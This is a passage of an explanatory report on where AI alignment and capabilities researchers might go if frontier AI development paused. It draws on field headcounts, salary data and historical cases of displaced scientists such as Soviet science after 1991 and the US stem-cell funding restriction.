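# How AI researchers' outside options differ from those of past displaced scientists

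## Who would be affected by a pause, and where they could go

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. It takes place in universities, nonprofits, government institutes and frontier labs, which are the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some researchers and campaigners have called for a pause in the development of more capable frontier models, by one company, one country or many countries. A pause would interrupt many scientific careers at once, as governments and funders have done before by cancelling programmes, cutting budgets or restricting research by law. Some of the scientists they displaced left science, some emigrated, and some stayed because somebody paid them to.

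A displaced scientist is a researcher whose job or line of work ends because of a cancellation, a funding cut or a legal restriction. Where displaced scientists go depends on their outside option, which is the best job or other use of their time available if they leave or lose their current job. An engineer with portable skills, which keep most of their market value with another employer or in another field, has a good outside option almost anywhere. But people don't always take the best-paid job. A researcher's mission value is the most yearly pay he or she would give up to do safety work rather than other work. For example, an alignment researcher who would accept up to $50,000 a year less than a rival offer to stay in safety work has a mission value of $50,000.

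Researchers who are willing to move still need vacancies, and safety organisations can employ and supervise only a limited number of people well within a given time. Governments and foundations can improve researchers' options with retention grants, which fund displaced scientists to stay in research, or in peaceful research, in their home countries.

### One company, one country or many

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for the widest kind of pause. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of the computation used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and would monitor runs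 above 10²². It would also restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose systems, training methods that evade monitoring, and faster AI chips and ways to make them. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, could continue. The halt might last decades. A capabilities researcher, someone whose work makes AI systems more powerful or cheaper to build, could not lawfully avoid the restrictions by changing employer. Moving abroad would not help much either if nearly every state joined, as the drafters expect.

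When only one country stops, foreign labs continue the same work and keep hiring. Scher and colleagues guess that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause. Their guess for a joint American and Chinese pause is a couple of years if nobody enforced it on the rest of the world.

National law could also produce a much smaller halt than a national pause. Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that would let a court in Washington halt a model's training. Rob Wiblin, who thinks the draft is far too weak, writes in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that the order would lapse after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. Few people would change careers because of a 45-day halt, and even fewer would move abroad.

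A company can pause on its own, as OpenAI did with parts of its training in 2026. Its spokesperson described the practice as routine, telling the press that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down" (People Matters, *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*). A capabilities researcher who dislikes the wait can apply to a competitor in the same city.

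### Whose work stops

Each of these pauses would affect capabilities researchers first. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) expects that an international agreement making frontier research illegal would reduce total effort on it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level. He calls the figure speculative, and it depends on how credible the enforcement is. Even at 10 per cent, most capabilities researchers would be looking for other work, and they might choose safety research, among other options.

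Some of the researchers a pause would affect already have doubts about their work. Robert O'Callahan resigned from a Google DeepMind team that was designing chips to make AI much faster and cheaper, because he thought AI was already progressing too fast. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes his announcement in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. Such chip design is on MIRI's restricted list, so a pause would have ended his project anyway. His resignation is evidence that a capabilities researcher may be glad to stop, but not that he would take up alignment.

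Technical safety (alignment) researchers at frontier labs share an employer with capabilities researchers, but the ban does not target their work. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would let labs continue serving existing models, so the labs would keep some income. Scher and colleagues also list, among the possible conditions for lifting the halt, a strong alignment field with a years-long record of solving problems, which would require alignment researchers to keep working during the halt.

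A pause on AI capabilities work would differ from most past displacements of scientists because it need not end any safety jobs. When a government cancels a particle accelerator or shuts down a weapons programme, the jobs on that project end.

A pause could end some safety jobs. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch until he resigned in the autumn of 2026, as he said in an essay that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. There would be no major launches during a long halt, so a job like his would lose most of its purpose. The treaty would also affect alignment experiments. It limits further training of existing models to 10²³ operations, and its list of restricted research makes no general exception for safety work. An alignment method that also made models much more capable could therefore be restricted.

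A pause would least directly affect safety researchers in nonprofits, universities and government institutes. Their salaries come from donors, university budgets and taxpayers, so a halt at the labs would not directly cut their funding. Small companies that study AI safety without training frontier models, such as the interpretability startup Goodfire, are closer to this group than to the labs, though they also need investors or customers. A pause would still reduce the supply of new models, so teams that test models for dangerous abilities would have less to do unless governments asked them to check that nobody was breaking the rules.

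### How many people

The best count of the whole safety field, Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, is a year old. It estimated that the field had about 600 full-time equivalent workers in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical safety, which includes policy, governance and advocacy. His 2022 figures were 300 and 100.

McAleese worked from lists of about 70 technical and 49 non-technical organisations. For each, he checked the team page, LinkedIn and published research, then made what he calls "an intuitive guess". His technical list holds 604 active full-time equivalents. The grouping by type of employer that follows is not his. Roughly 90 work at companies that develop frontier models: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. About 130 work in university groups, about 50 in government bodies (nearly all at the UK's AI Security Institute),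 and the remaining 330 or so at nonprofits, training programmes and small companies.

A method that starts from organisations misses people who do safety research somewhere that doesn't advertise it. It will usually leave out a professor who spends half the week on alignment in an ordinary machine-learning department. It will also leave out many researchers in China, where the technical list has one group, at Peking University. McAleese counted only teams that work on safety full-time, and he concedes that labs may have many other staff who work on it some of the time.

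One reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years rose with each revision, and suggested that the true present total might be 50 to 100 per cent higher, or 900 to 1,200 technical workers. McAleese's reply partly answers this. His older model assumed that every organisation began with one person and grew steadily, while the newer one gives each organisation its present size from the year it was founded. This inflates the estimates for early years but doesn't affect the one for 2025. However, he had also added organisations, so his list is probably still incomplete.

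The lab figures are a better reason to think the total is too low. When OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI declined to give the columnist Parmy Olson their safety headcounts, she turned to Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, which crawled LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Her March 2026 column, which Mint ran as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, reports 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119, three times McAleese's number.

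Part of the gap arises because Glass.ai used a broad definition that included security staff, people who protect users' mental health, temporary fellows and participants in bug-bounty schemes. Few of these people would call themselves alignment researchers. But three of the labs told Olson that her figure was too low, and Anthropic said that it "materially understates the number of people whose day job is reducing risks". The labs did not give their own figures, so their complaint is hard to assess.

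The share of technical safety workers a pause would affect depends on which count is used. By McAleese's count, about one in seven works at a company whose development work would stop. If Glass.ai's 373 replaces his 85 for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the technical field grows to nearly 900 people, two in five of them at such companies. The share for alignment research in the narrow sense is probably between the two.

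No one seems to have updated McAleese's count in 2026. If the technical field kept growing at his fitted rate of 21 per cent a year, it would number about 730 by the autumn. The labs may well have grown faster. A reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated growth on the capabilities side at 30 to 40 per cent a year, and pointed out that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000.

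The most useful numbers on capabilities researchers come from MIRI, which wanted to know how many people a treaty's inspectors would have to track. The commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives figures for progressively broader groups.

| Who | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People whom David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI lab, would trust with a giant compute budget | "sub-150" | His own remark in a 2025 interview |
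| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | Common belief, with Luan's remark in support |
| Technical staff of the top AI companies | About 5,000 | 2,708 names on the contributor lists of six models, plus an allowance for companies such as Anthropic and xAI |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | About 70,000 | No derivation |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million | Staff totals of ten firms, which sum to 896,000 |
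| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions | Users of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, students of a popular online course and similar figures |

Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate of the people relevant to frontier development. The 5,000 figure is more reliable for the labs themselves, though nearly half of it is estimated rather than counted. Contributor lists name everyone who helped with a model, which can include safety staff, so some people may be in both MIRI's 5,000 and McAleese's 600. Luan's number is one employer's opinion of how many people he would put in charge of the money, and building a frontier model takes many more.

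On these rough figures, the technical field as McAleese counts it would double if one in eight of those 5,000 moved into alignment research. Capabilities researchers moving into safety could therefore affect the size of the safety workforce more than safety researchers leaving it. This assumes that humans still do most of the research. Scher expects AI systems to take over a growing share, perhaps all of it by the time an agreement takes effect, in which case some of these jobs would disappear before any pause began.

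### Telling the outcomes apart

After a pause, safety researchers could scatter, move abroad, or concentrate in funded safety posts. An observer could find out which had happened by listing everyone in safety research the day before the pause and looking them up again a year or two later.

Scattering means leaving safety work. A former alignment researcher who now builds trading models at a bank has scattered, and so has one whose lab has moved them to its product team. Moving abroad means that the researcher's main job is now in a different country. A researcher can do both, so observers have to record the type of work as well as the country. If a researcher leaves San Francisco for the AI Security Institute in London, the United States loses them but the safety field does not. If they instead join a foreign lab to build stronger models, both lose them, and they add to the work that the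 pause was meant to stop.

Concentration means that people stay in safety research in their home country, in jobs funded by a philanthropist, a government or a lab's own safety budget, and that a growing share of the workforce holds such jobs. It also includes people who join safety research from capabilities research. A capabilities researcher who goes to a bank does not scatter the safety workforce, because they were never part of it.

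Some researchers would leave or lose their jobs even without a pause. Robinson left OpenAI, and Mowshowitz reports that the company fired three safety researchers in the same week. The field has also been growing, so an unchanged headcount would still mean a loss relative to trend. If 730 people worked in technical safety just before a pause and 730 a year later, the field would have about 150 fewer people than its earlier growth would have produced.

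An updated version of McAleese's table would show totals by employer but could not track individuals. A crawl of LinkedIn profiles like Glass.ai's could track many of them. Governments might collect the data themselves under an international agreement. MIRI's draft suggests monitoring the employment of people who used to do restricted research or who work in neighbouring areas, and alignment research is among the closest of those areas. *Article IX*, a closely related treaty text on the If Anyone Builds It website, also suggests monitoring these people's whereabouts.

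## What scientists did when their programmes ended

Researchers have used publication records, surveys and tax data to compare what several groups of scientists did before and after they were displaced. The best evidence comes from Soviet science after 1991, American stem-cell research after 2001, and sudden cuts in American university grants between 2001 and 2017. In the Soviet case, by one estimate, ten times as many scientists left science as left the country, although politicians and journalists worried mostly about emigration.

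### Soviet science after 1991

Science lost most of its public funding when the Soviet Union collapsed. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2011) describes scientists who earned $7 a month, or for a time nothing, when the average Russian wage was about $26 a month. Almost any private employer could outbid a laboratory. Scientists had also just gained the freedom to travel, work with foreigners and take private jobs, so some who left in these years may have wanted to leave long before.

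The US National Academies cite an OECD estimate that the number of scientists and engineers employed by Russian institutes fell from close to a million in 1991 to between 650,000 and 750,000 in 1994. According to Russian government figures that Ganguli reproduces, by 1993 the number of researchers had dropped by 31 per cent in industrial science and 35 per cent in higher education, but by only 6.5 per cent in the Academy of Sciences, where most basic research took place. Academy researchers may have been reluctant to leave because their posts were the most prestigious. But some of the people still counted may no longer have been doing research, since an institute that paid almost nothing had little reason to take anybody off its books.

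*Post-Cold War Diaspora of Russian Particle Physicists* (2025) estimates that, over the 1990s and 2000s combined, roughly half of Russia's researchers left the profession for business, education or technical services, about 45 per cent stayed active in their fields, and 5 per cent emigrated permanently. These round figures are probably rough. Many of those who stayed active relied partly on foreign money, through grants, short contracts abroad or a second affiliation. The published version of Ganguli's *Saving Soviet Science* (2017) shows that small philanthropic grants also kept some scientists in research.

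Mathematicians emigrated at a higher rate. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran (2012) traced 12,224 Soviet mathematicians who had published at least one paper between 1970 and 1989. They counted as émigrés those whose most frequent address on papers published after 1992 was outside the former Soviet Union. By that test, 1,051 emigrated (nearly 9 per cent), 336 of them to the United States. Anyone who emigrated and never published again, such as a mathematician who became a programmer in Tel Aviv, would be counted as having stayed.

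Before they left, the émigrés were already publishing more than the mathematicians who stayed. Between 1978 and 1991, the median future émigré to the United States published 13 papers, compared with 5 for those who stayed. Between 1992 and 2008, the median rose to 21 for the émigrés and fell to 1 for those who stayed.

Some of the fall in the stayers' output would have happened anyway, so it doesn't show that half of them gave up mathematics. The median for American mathematicians in the same study also dropped, from 3 papers to 1, because many people who were active in the 1970s and 1980s later retired or slowed down. The émigrés' rise is partly due to the study's method, which could identify émigrés only if they kept publishing.

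Other fields show similar selection. Ganguli's *Who Leaves and Who Stays?* covers more than 15,000 Russian scientists who were publishing in the top Soviet journals just before the collapse. Those who emigrated were younger, more often men, and more productive than those who stayed. In mathematics, though, Borjas and Doran found that émigrés to the United States were slightly older than those who stayed.

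A majority of the most successful Russian mathematicians may have worked abroad. Times Higher Education's *Russian maths stars are excelling abroad* reports that, among authors with Russian names in the top 25 mathematics journals, 203 worked outside Russia and 83 inside. This count overstates recent emigration because it includes people whose grandparents emigrated. Timorin and Sterligov also used surnames, but tracked affiliations over time. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reports their finding that about 70 per cent of mathematicians with common Russian names had a Russian affiliation in 1994. The share fell to about 50 per cent during the 1990s and then levelled off, while the share with both a Russian and a Western post grew to about a quarter.

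The arrivals also displaced other mathematicians. In 1991–92, citizens of eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union made up 13 per cent of newly hired mathematics faculty in the United States, and unemployment among new American mathematics PhDs reached 12 per cent. Borjas and Doran estimate that an American whose research fields matched Soviet ones perfectly published about 2.2 fewer papers between 1992 and 2008 than one whose fields were unrelated. The average American in their sample published 6.8. Weaker mathematicians in the overlapping fields became more likely to move to lesser institutions or stop publishing. Universities had a fairly fixed number of posts, and strong newcomers took some of them. Junior alignment researchers could face the same competition if a pause led many capabilities researchers to apply for safety jobs.

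### American stem-cell research after 2001

On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed on that date. A cell line is a population of cells that keeps growing in the laboratory. Scientists could still work on newer lines with private or state money, but most academic biomedical research in the United States depended on federal grants (Levine, 2006, *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*). Bush said that more than sixty lines would qualify, but five years later only 21 did.

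Britain had more permissive rules, which let scientists create and clone embryos for research (*Stem cell scientists may look overseas*, The Daily Northwestern, 2002). The best-known emigrant was Roger Pedersen, who left the University of California at San Francisco for the United Kingdom in 2001. He had decided to leave before Bush announced the policy, and he cited political uncertainty about his research.

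To find out how typical Pedersen was, Levine sent a web survey in autumn 2005 to 1,033 stem-cell scientists at American universities and nonprofit institutes, and 365 gave usable answers. A few months later he put similar questions to biomedical scientists in less contentious fields and received 1,029 usable answers. Among laboratory heads, 34 per cent of the stem-cell scientists thought they would probably leave their institution within three or four years to do stem-cell work elsewhere. The figure for other biomedical scientists was 21 per cent. About three-quarters of the junior researchers in both groups expected to move, as postdocs and graduate students usually do.

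People who feel threatened may be more likely to answer a survey about the threat, so the measured gap between the two groups could be too large. This is less of a problem for Levine's comparison between American states, some of which had their own restrictions on embryo research or cloning techniques. Low pay or weak universities in those states would have made biomedical scientists of every kind want to leave, so Levine estimated how much more the restrictions mattered to stem-cell scientists than to the others. Working in a restrictive state raised a stem-cell scientist's stated likelihood of moving by 1.1 points on a ten-point scale. Scientists with tenure and those over 55 were less likely to expect a move.

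Few respondents chose policy as the most important factor in a decision to move. Among laboratory heads, 37 per cent chose the strength of the network of collaborators and 15 per cent chose state funding for stem-cell research. Among junior researchers, 35 per cent chose the availability of tenure and 11 per cent chose state funding. Yet when Levine described a hypothetical $380 million programme in New Jersey, respondents' average interest in working there rose from 3.0 to 6.9 out of ten, so people may underrate the importance of funding until they have a specific offer to consider.

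Employers at home and abroad were recruiting stem-cell scientists. Levine also wrote up the survey in *Research policy and the mobility of US stem cell scientists* (2006). As quoted in California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006), the paper found that stem-cell scientists were significantly more likely than other biomedical scientists to have received a job offer in the previous year. The difference was especially clear for offers from overseas, according to BioEdge's *Are Stem Cell Scientists Migrating?*, and stem-cell scientists also received a disproportionate number of offers from California. *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* finds that permissive policies helped to predict which countries the scientists preferred. China appealed to American biomedical scientists in general, but mainly to those in the Chinese diaspora.

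However, legal changes seem to have had only a small effect on where American stem-cell researchers relocated, though the work did become concentrated in states that supported it. In November 2004, California's voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research over ten years. Lawsuits delayed the first grants until April 2006, nearly five years after Bush's announcement.

Furman, Murray and Stern tracked research in the United States and elsewhere that built on the discoveries of 1998 to 2001. American output was about 35 to 40 per cent lower than they would have expected without the policy, though the shortfall shrank in later years. There was no long-term decline in papers in elite journals or in papers that Americans wrote with foreign collaborators. A well-connected scientist could probably keep working on the restricted science by collaborating with a laboratory abroad, without moving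 there.

### Sudden cuts in federal grants

In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues (2023) studied smaller shocks with much better data on careers. They linked records of everyone paid from research grants at 22 American universities between 2001 and 2017 to tax and census files. They found 61 federal research programmes whose funding fell by at least 40 per cent in one year and later recovered. They compared about 1,300 people who had depended mainly on those programmes with about 16,700 whose programmes never had such a cut.

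The people who lost funding became about 30 per cent less likely to work at a university. About half of the sample worked at one in any given year, so the drop was roughly 15 percentage points. Only 16 per cent of the sample were faculty, while 43 per cent were graduate students, postdocs or research scientists, and most of the rest were support staff. The result may therefore apply more to people who were still building careers than to professors.

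Researchers who left the university did not usually join technology start-ups. The chance of working at a brand-new high-tech firm fell by about 80 per cent, from 0.23 per cent a year. People became more likely to join new businesses in general, many of which are small firms such as coffee shops. Babina and colleagues found no consistent change in employment at older companies and no significant change in average wages.

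Researchers replaced some of the lost money with company funding. Their federal funding fell by about 28 per cent and their total funding by 14 per cent, while private funding rose by 29 per cent in fields that already had some. They published about 15 per cent fewer papers, with the sharpest losses in basic research, and became about twice as likely to be named on a patent. Headcounts do not show a loss when a researcher stays in post but does different work for a different funder.

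The programmes' budgets recovered within three years, but the affected researchers' own federal funding stayed lower for longer. After a cut, graduate students join other projects and teams find other sponsors, and restoring the budget doesn't automatically bring them back. Babina and colleagues had data only on jobs in the United States, so they could not tell how many people went abroad.

### The 2025 cuts and some older cases

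Foreign employers became a serious option again in 2025, when the Trump administration froze or cancelled many American research grants. *Nature* polled its readers that March, and three-quarters of the roughly 1,600 scientists in the United States who replied said they were considering leaving the country. The journal also reported that scientists there had sent 32 per cent more applications for foreign posts through its jobs site in the first quarter than a year earlier. The poll mostly reflects the views of people angry or worried enough to reply, and after 2001, far more scientists showed interest in moving than actually moved. The applications are better evidence because they take some effort, but one person can send many and accept none of the jobs.

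Three older cases are useful comparisons, though their records are less systematic. The Apollo programme employed about 400,000 people at its peak in the mid-1960s, and cuts began before the first Moon landing. The American aerospace industry was shrinking by 1970, and many of its engineers found work in other industries.

In 1993, Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator under construction in Texas. Some of its physicists joined other laboratories, including CERN near Geneva, and others used their mathematical and programming skills in finance and software.

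During the first AI winter in the mid-1970s, British and American funders cut support for artificial intelligence because of disappointing results. Many researchers carried on in university departments. Some left Britain for the United States, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had struggled to find funding at home.

### When scientists scattered, emigrated or stayed

In the table below, the entries for the last three cases and several entries on pay and skills are judgements based on the general history. Nobody seems to have measured them consistently across cases.

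| Case | What ended | Pay outside the field | Fit of skills | Demand abroad | Money to stay | Main destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet science, 1991 | Most public funding | Far above scientific salaries | Good enough for business and technical work | Strong for the most productive | Small foreign grants and contracts | Other work at home; many of the best went abroad |
| US stem-cell research, 2001 | Federal money for work on new cell lines | No sudden change | Very good in neighbouring biology | Strong | Private money; large state funds after 2004 | Research at home, increasingly in supportive states |
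| US grant cuts, 2001–2017 | At least 40% of a programme's funding, temporarily | No clear gain | Mixed | Not measured | Some company funding | Many left universities |
| US research cuts, 2025 | Many federal grants | Varies by field | Varies by field | Growing interest in foreign posts | Uneven | Too early to tell |
| Apollo, around 1970 | Contracts for the Moon programme | Modest, in a slump | Good in general engineering | Weak | Little | Other industries at home |
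| Super Collider, 1993 | One accelerator | High in finance | Good in computing and finance | Strong at CERN | Posts at other US laboratories | Split between physics and other work |
| First AI winter, 1970s | Many AI grants | Modest | Good in computer science | Good for British researchers in the US | University posts | Universities, some of them abroad |

Scientists dispersed when other work in their own country paid better or was more secure and nobody replaced their lost funding. Russia in the 1990s is the extreme case. Higher pay was apparently not essential, since the university researchers in Babina's study left without a clear rise in wages. Many junior people had jobs only as long as the grant lasted.

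Emigration depended more on what foreign employers wanted than on scientists' reasons to leave. Low pay gave nearly every Soviet scientist a reason to go, but those with strong publication records were more likely to emigrate. Physicists from the Super Collider could join CERN because it was also building a large accelerator. Engineers who lost their jobs after Apollo had few comparable employers abroad.

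Scientists mostly stayed in research when they received replacement money or could keep their post while changing topic. The stem-cell scientists had both. However, patents increased after federal cuts, which suggests that replacement money may change the work.

These seven cases, one of them unfinished, support only a rough expectation. The table has four columns that might explain the outcome, so more than one explanation will fit so few cases. Soviet emigration, for example, could have depended on low pay, foreign demand or the opening of the borders, and all three changed within a few years. The sample is also biased towards dramatic endings, because a programme that closed quietly while its staff found similar jobs nearby would leave economists little to study.

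Comparisons within a single case are more convincing because the country and period stay the same. Levine compared scientists in restrictive states with others doing similar work under different rules. Babina and colleagues compared researchers whose programmes had sudden cuts with colleagues in the same university departments whose programmes did not. Both comparisons suggest that changes in permission or funding affect where some scientists work, or want to work, even when most do not move.

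### Why stem cells are the closest match for a one-country pause

If the United States alone paused frontier AI development, the country would still be rich and the forbidden work would still be legal elsewhere. Both were also true under the stem-cell restriction. A biologist in San Francisco in 2002 still had a salary, a working laboratory and colleagues nearby, and could continue with adult stem cells or the approved lines. If she moved to Britain, a likely reason was that a particular experiment was easier to do there.

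A Soviet physicist who left in 1992 might have been escaping unpaid wages, a laboratory with intermittent water and telephone service, or the political system. Switching to chemistry would not have helped, because chemistry had no money either. His departure is therefore weak evidence of how a well-paid American researcher would respond to a ban on one line of work.

Bush withheld federal money from stem-cell research but did not ban it, so California's taxpayers could pay for it instead. A national pause, by contrast, would forbid restricted AI research no matter who paid for it. With no American substitute, capabilities researchers would probably join foreign labs at a higher rate than stem-cell scientists did.

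Alignment researchers are more like the biologists who worked only on adult stem cells. These biologists shared a field with the controversial research, but Bush's policy did not restrict their federal funding. Levine found that restrictive states had almost the same effect on all stem-cell scientists (1.1 points) as on those in embryonic research (1.2 points). But the two figures were bound to be similar, because 73 per cent of his respondents used human embryonic cells or expected to, and he counted them all in the second group. His survey does not show whether the adult stem-cell scientists also wanted to leave. If they were content to stay, that would be a reason to expect an American pause to send capabilities researchers abroad but leave most alignment researchers where they were.

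## Pay, equity and the decision to leave

American stem-cell scientists could switch topics after 2001 with little change in pay, but an AI researcher who leaves a frontier lab for a nonprofit or a university can lose most of their income. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates yearly pay at about $50,000 for postdocs, $1 million for most frontier-lab researchers and more than $30 million for a few stars. These are rough estimates. The lab figure comes from Levels.fyi, where employees report their own pay, and the figure for stars comes from news reports.

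### Salary and stock

Stock makes up more than half of a typical million-dollar package. The Wall Street Journal found that OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees received an average of $1.5 million each in stock in 2025, according to *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). CTech's *OpenAI is paying $1.5 million per employee in equity* attributes the figure to Equilar, a company that collects pay data.

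Fore puts stock awards at 46 per cent of OpenAI's revenue, whereas CTech gives that figure for salaries and benefits. Fore's version fits the arithmetic better, because 4,000 awards of $1.5 million come to $6 billion, which is 46 per cent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue of roughly $13 billion. The $1.5 million is therefore probably one year's stock rather than a total over several years.

The average is a poor guide to what a typical researcher gets. It covers lawyers and sales staff as well as scientists, and a few huge awards can raise it a lot. As an invented example, if 40 people had received $50 million each, the other 3,960 would have averaged about $1 million. Neither article gives a median. Meta allegedly offered some OpenAI researchers $100 million, and CTech mentions reports of packages worth up to $1 billion, but few alignment researchers could expect anything similar.

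Job advertisements are more reliable for salaries, though they leave out the value of any stock. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* lists a salary of $350,000 to $500,000, and OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* lists $250,000 to $445,000. OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (2026) lists $295,000 to $445,000. Both companies add stock. Anthropic has also advertised a model-training job at $500,000 to $850,000.

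Nonprofit pay varies widely. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, offers technical staff about $286,000 to $503,000, according to its job listings (METR, 2026). It is open to paying "much higher" for exceptional researchers. FAR.AI, another Berkeley nonprofit, offers $120,000 to $190,000 (FAR.AI, *Research Scientist*).

Government institutes pay about as much as FAR.AI. NIST's *AI Research Scientist, Applied Systems* (2026) lists a salary of about $122,000 to $197,000 for a post at CAISI, the American government's institute for testing AI. In Britain, the AI Security Institute's *Control Red Team* lists £65,000 to £145,000 (roughly $85,000 to $190,000 at $1.30 to the pound), plus a large pension contribution. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, has offered research engineers less, about £45,500 to £51,200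 on a twelve-month contract.

| Employer and type of work | Advertised salary | Stock |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, model training | $500,000–$850,000 | Yes |
| Anthropic, alignment | $350,000–$500,000 | Yes |
| OpenAI, alignment | $250,000–$445,000 | Yes |
| METR, technical staff | $286,000–$503,000 | No |
| FAR.AI, research scientist | $120,000–$190,000 | No |
| NIST, research scientist at CAISI | $122,000–$197,000 | No |
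| AI Security Institute, control research | £65,000–£145,000 | No |
| Alan Turing Institute, research engineer | £45,500–£51,200 | No |

A researcher who leaves a lab's alignment team for METR may keep the same salary and lose only the stock. One who leaves for FAR.AI or a government institute would usually lose the stock and more than half the salary. Within Anthropic, the midpoint of the model-training pay range is $250,000 higher than that of the alignment range, but the model-training job may require more experience.

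Government pay may already be too low to fill every post. NIST recruited for the CAISI job under a procedure for occupations with "a severe shortage of candidates". However, that phrase is standard legal wording, and agencies use the procedure to hire faster.

### When a researcher would stay

Economists would expect a researcher to compare the value of safety work with the pay it costs them. He or she stays in safety work if:

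**mission value > outside pay − safety pay − cost of moving**

All four are yearly amounts. The cost of moving includes months without pay, time spent retraining and the expense of a new home. It is mostly one-off, so the researcher has to spread it over the years he or she expects to stay in the new job.

Suppose safety pay is $200,000, outside pay is $600,000 and moving costs nothing. Only researchers with a mission value above $400,000 stay. Suppose also that mission value follows an exponential distribution with a mean of $300,000, so that many people would give up a little pay and a few would give up a great deal. The share who stay is e^(−400/300), or 26 per cent. If a pause cuts outside pay to $350,000, the threshold falls to $150,000 and the share rises to e^(−150/300), or 61 per cent.

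A safety salary of $200,000 is slightly above the top of the ranges at FAR.AI and CAISI, but well below the bottom of METR's. The $600,000 is less than Epoch AI's estimate for frontier-lab researchers because not every alignment researcher could get a lab job, and many would compare safety work with ordinary software engineering or finance. A moving cost of $100,000 spread over four years would lower the first threshold to $375,000 and raise the share who stay from 26 to 29 per cent.

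Nobody has measured the mean mission value of alignment researchers, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Mean mission value | Share who stay with outside pay of $600,000 | Share who stay with outside pay of $350,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 7% | 37% |
| $300,000 | 26% | 61% |
| $600,000 | 51% | 78% |

Lower outside pay raises the share who stay in every row, but a pause could also change mission value. Someone who took a pay cut because dangerous AI seemed only a few years away might feel less urgency once development had stopped. Others might value the work more because they would have time to finish it. In the example, a pause would cause more people to leave only if mean mission value fell from $300,000 to below $112,500, a drop of more than 60 per cent.

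The rule also assumes that the researcher has a safety job to stay in. Many of the university researchers who lost federal grants probably had no job to stay in. A moving cost gives people a reason to stay only while they have a job. Once the job ends, they have to move anyway, and a bank may be no harder to join than a nonprofit.

### Who has already turned down higher pay

The 61 per cent figure is based on the assumption that current safety researchers are a random sample of people with the right skills. But many of them chose safety work knowing that they could earn more elsewhere. Suppose a researcher at a nonprofit earns $200,000 and has turned down a $600,000 job outside safety. Ignoring moving costs, this person's mission value is at least $400,000. A pause that narrowed the gap to $150,000 would give the researcher even less reason to leave, so nearly everyone who chose safety work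 over higher pay should stay.

They might still leave for a bigger offer. If a company in a country that had not paused offered $700,000, the gap would grow to $500,000. Under the same exponential distribution, 72 per cent of those who had accepted a $400,000 gap would also accept this one.

Safety researchers at frontier labs have not faced the same choice, because they do safety work for lab pay and may never have had to give up income for it. An alignment researcher who chooses Anthropic over FAR.AI stays in safety work either way, so the choice reveals little about the researcher's mission value. The 61 per cent therefore applies best to lab staff whose safety jobs end and who can find only a replacement that pays $200,000. If they could still earn $600,000 elsewhere, the figure would be 26 per cent.

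An estimate for the whole field depends on the share of technical safety workers at frontier companies, which is between one in seven and two in five. Suppose every lab safety job ends and everyone outside the labs has already accepted the $400,000 gap. Between 84 and 94 per cent of the field then stays if outside pay falls to $350,000, and between 71 and 89 per cent stays if it remains at $600,000.

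These percentages are probably too high for people outside the labs. A doctoral student on a stipend may never have had a $600,000 offer, and a nonprofit researcher whom the labs rejected has not turned down lab pay. But the labs would probably keep some of their safety teams. The main uncertainty is how a few hundred lab employees would react to a large pay cut, because few of them have had to take one.

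### Why earlier displaced scientists faced a different choice

In the early 1990s, an ordinary job could nearly quadruple some Russian scientists' income. The ratio is even larger in AI safety, where a FAR.AI scientist in the middle of the salary range earns $155,000 and Epoch AI's figure for a typical lab researcher is more than six times that.

But those Russian scientists could not live on their laboratory pay, however much they valued physics. The decision rule treats a dollar as equally important at every income, which is a reasonable simplification for someone choosing between $200,000 and $600,000 but not for someone who cannot buy food.

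The Soviet collapse reduced pay inside science, which made other jobs relatively more attractive. A pause would instead reduce demand in the industry that makes many of the best offers to alignment researchers, so safety work could become relatively better paid even if safety salaries stayed the same. This would not help if safety salaries also fell, for instance because donors had their wealth in AI shares.

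None of the seven earlier cases shows such a fall in outside pay. When Congress cancelled the Super Collider, financial firms kept hiring people with mathematical skills. For alignment researchers, the size of the fall would depend on how much of their outside pay comes from competition between frontier labs.

### How a pause could lower lab pay

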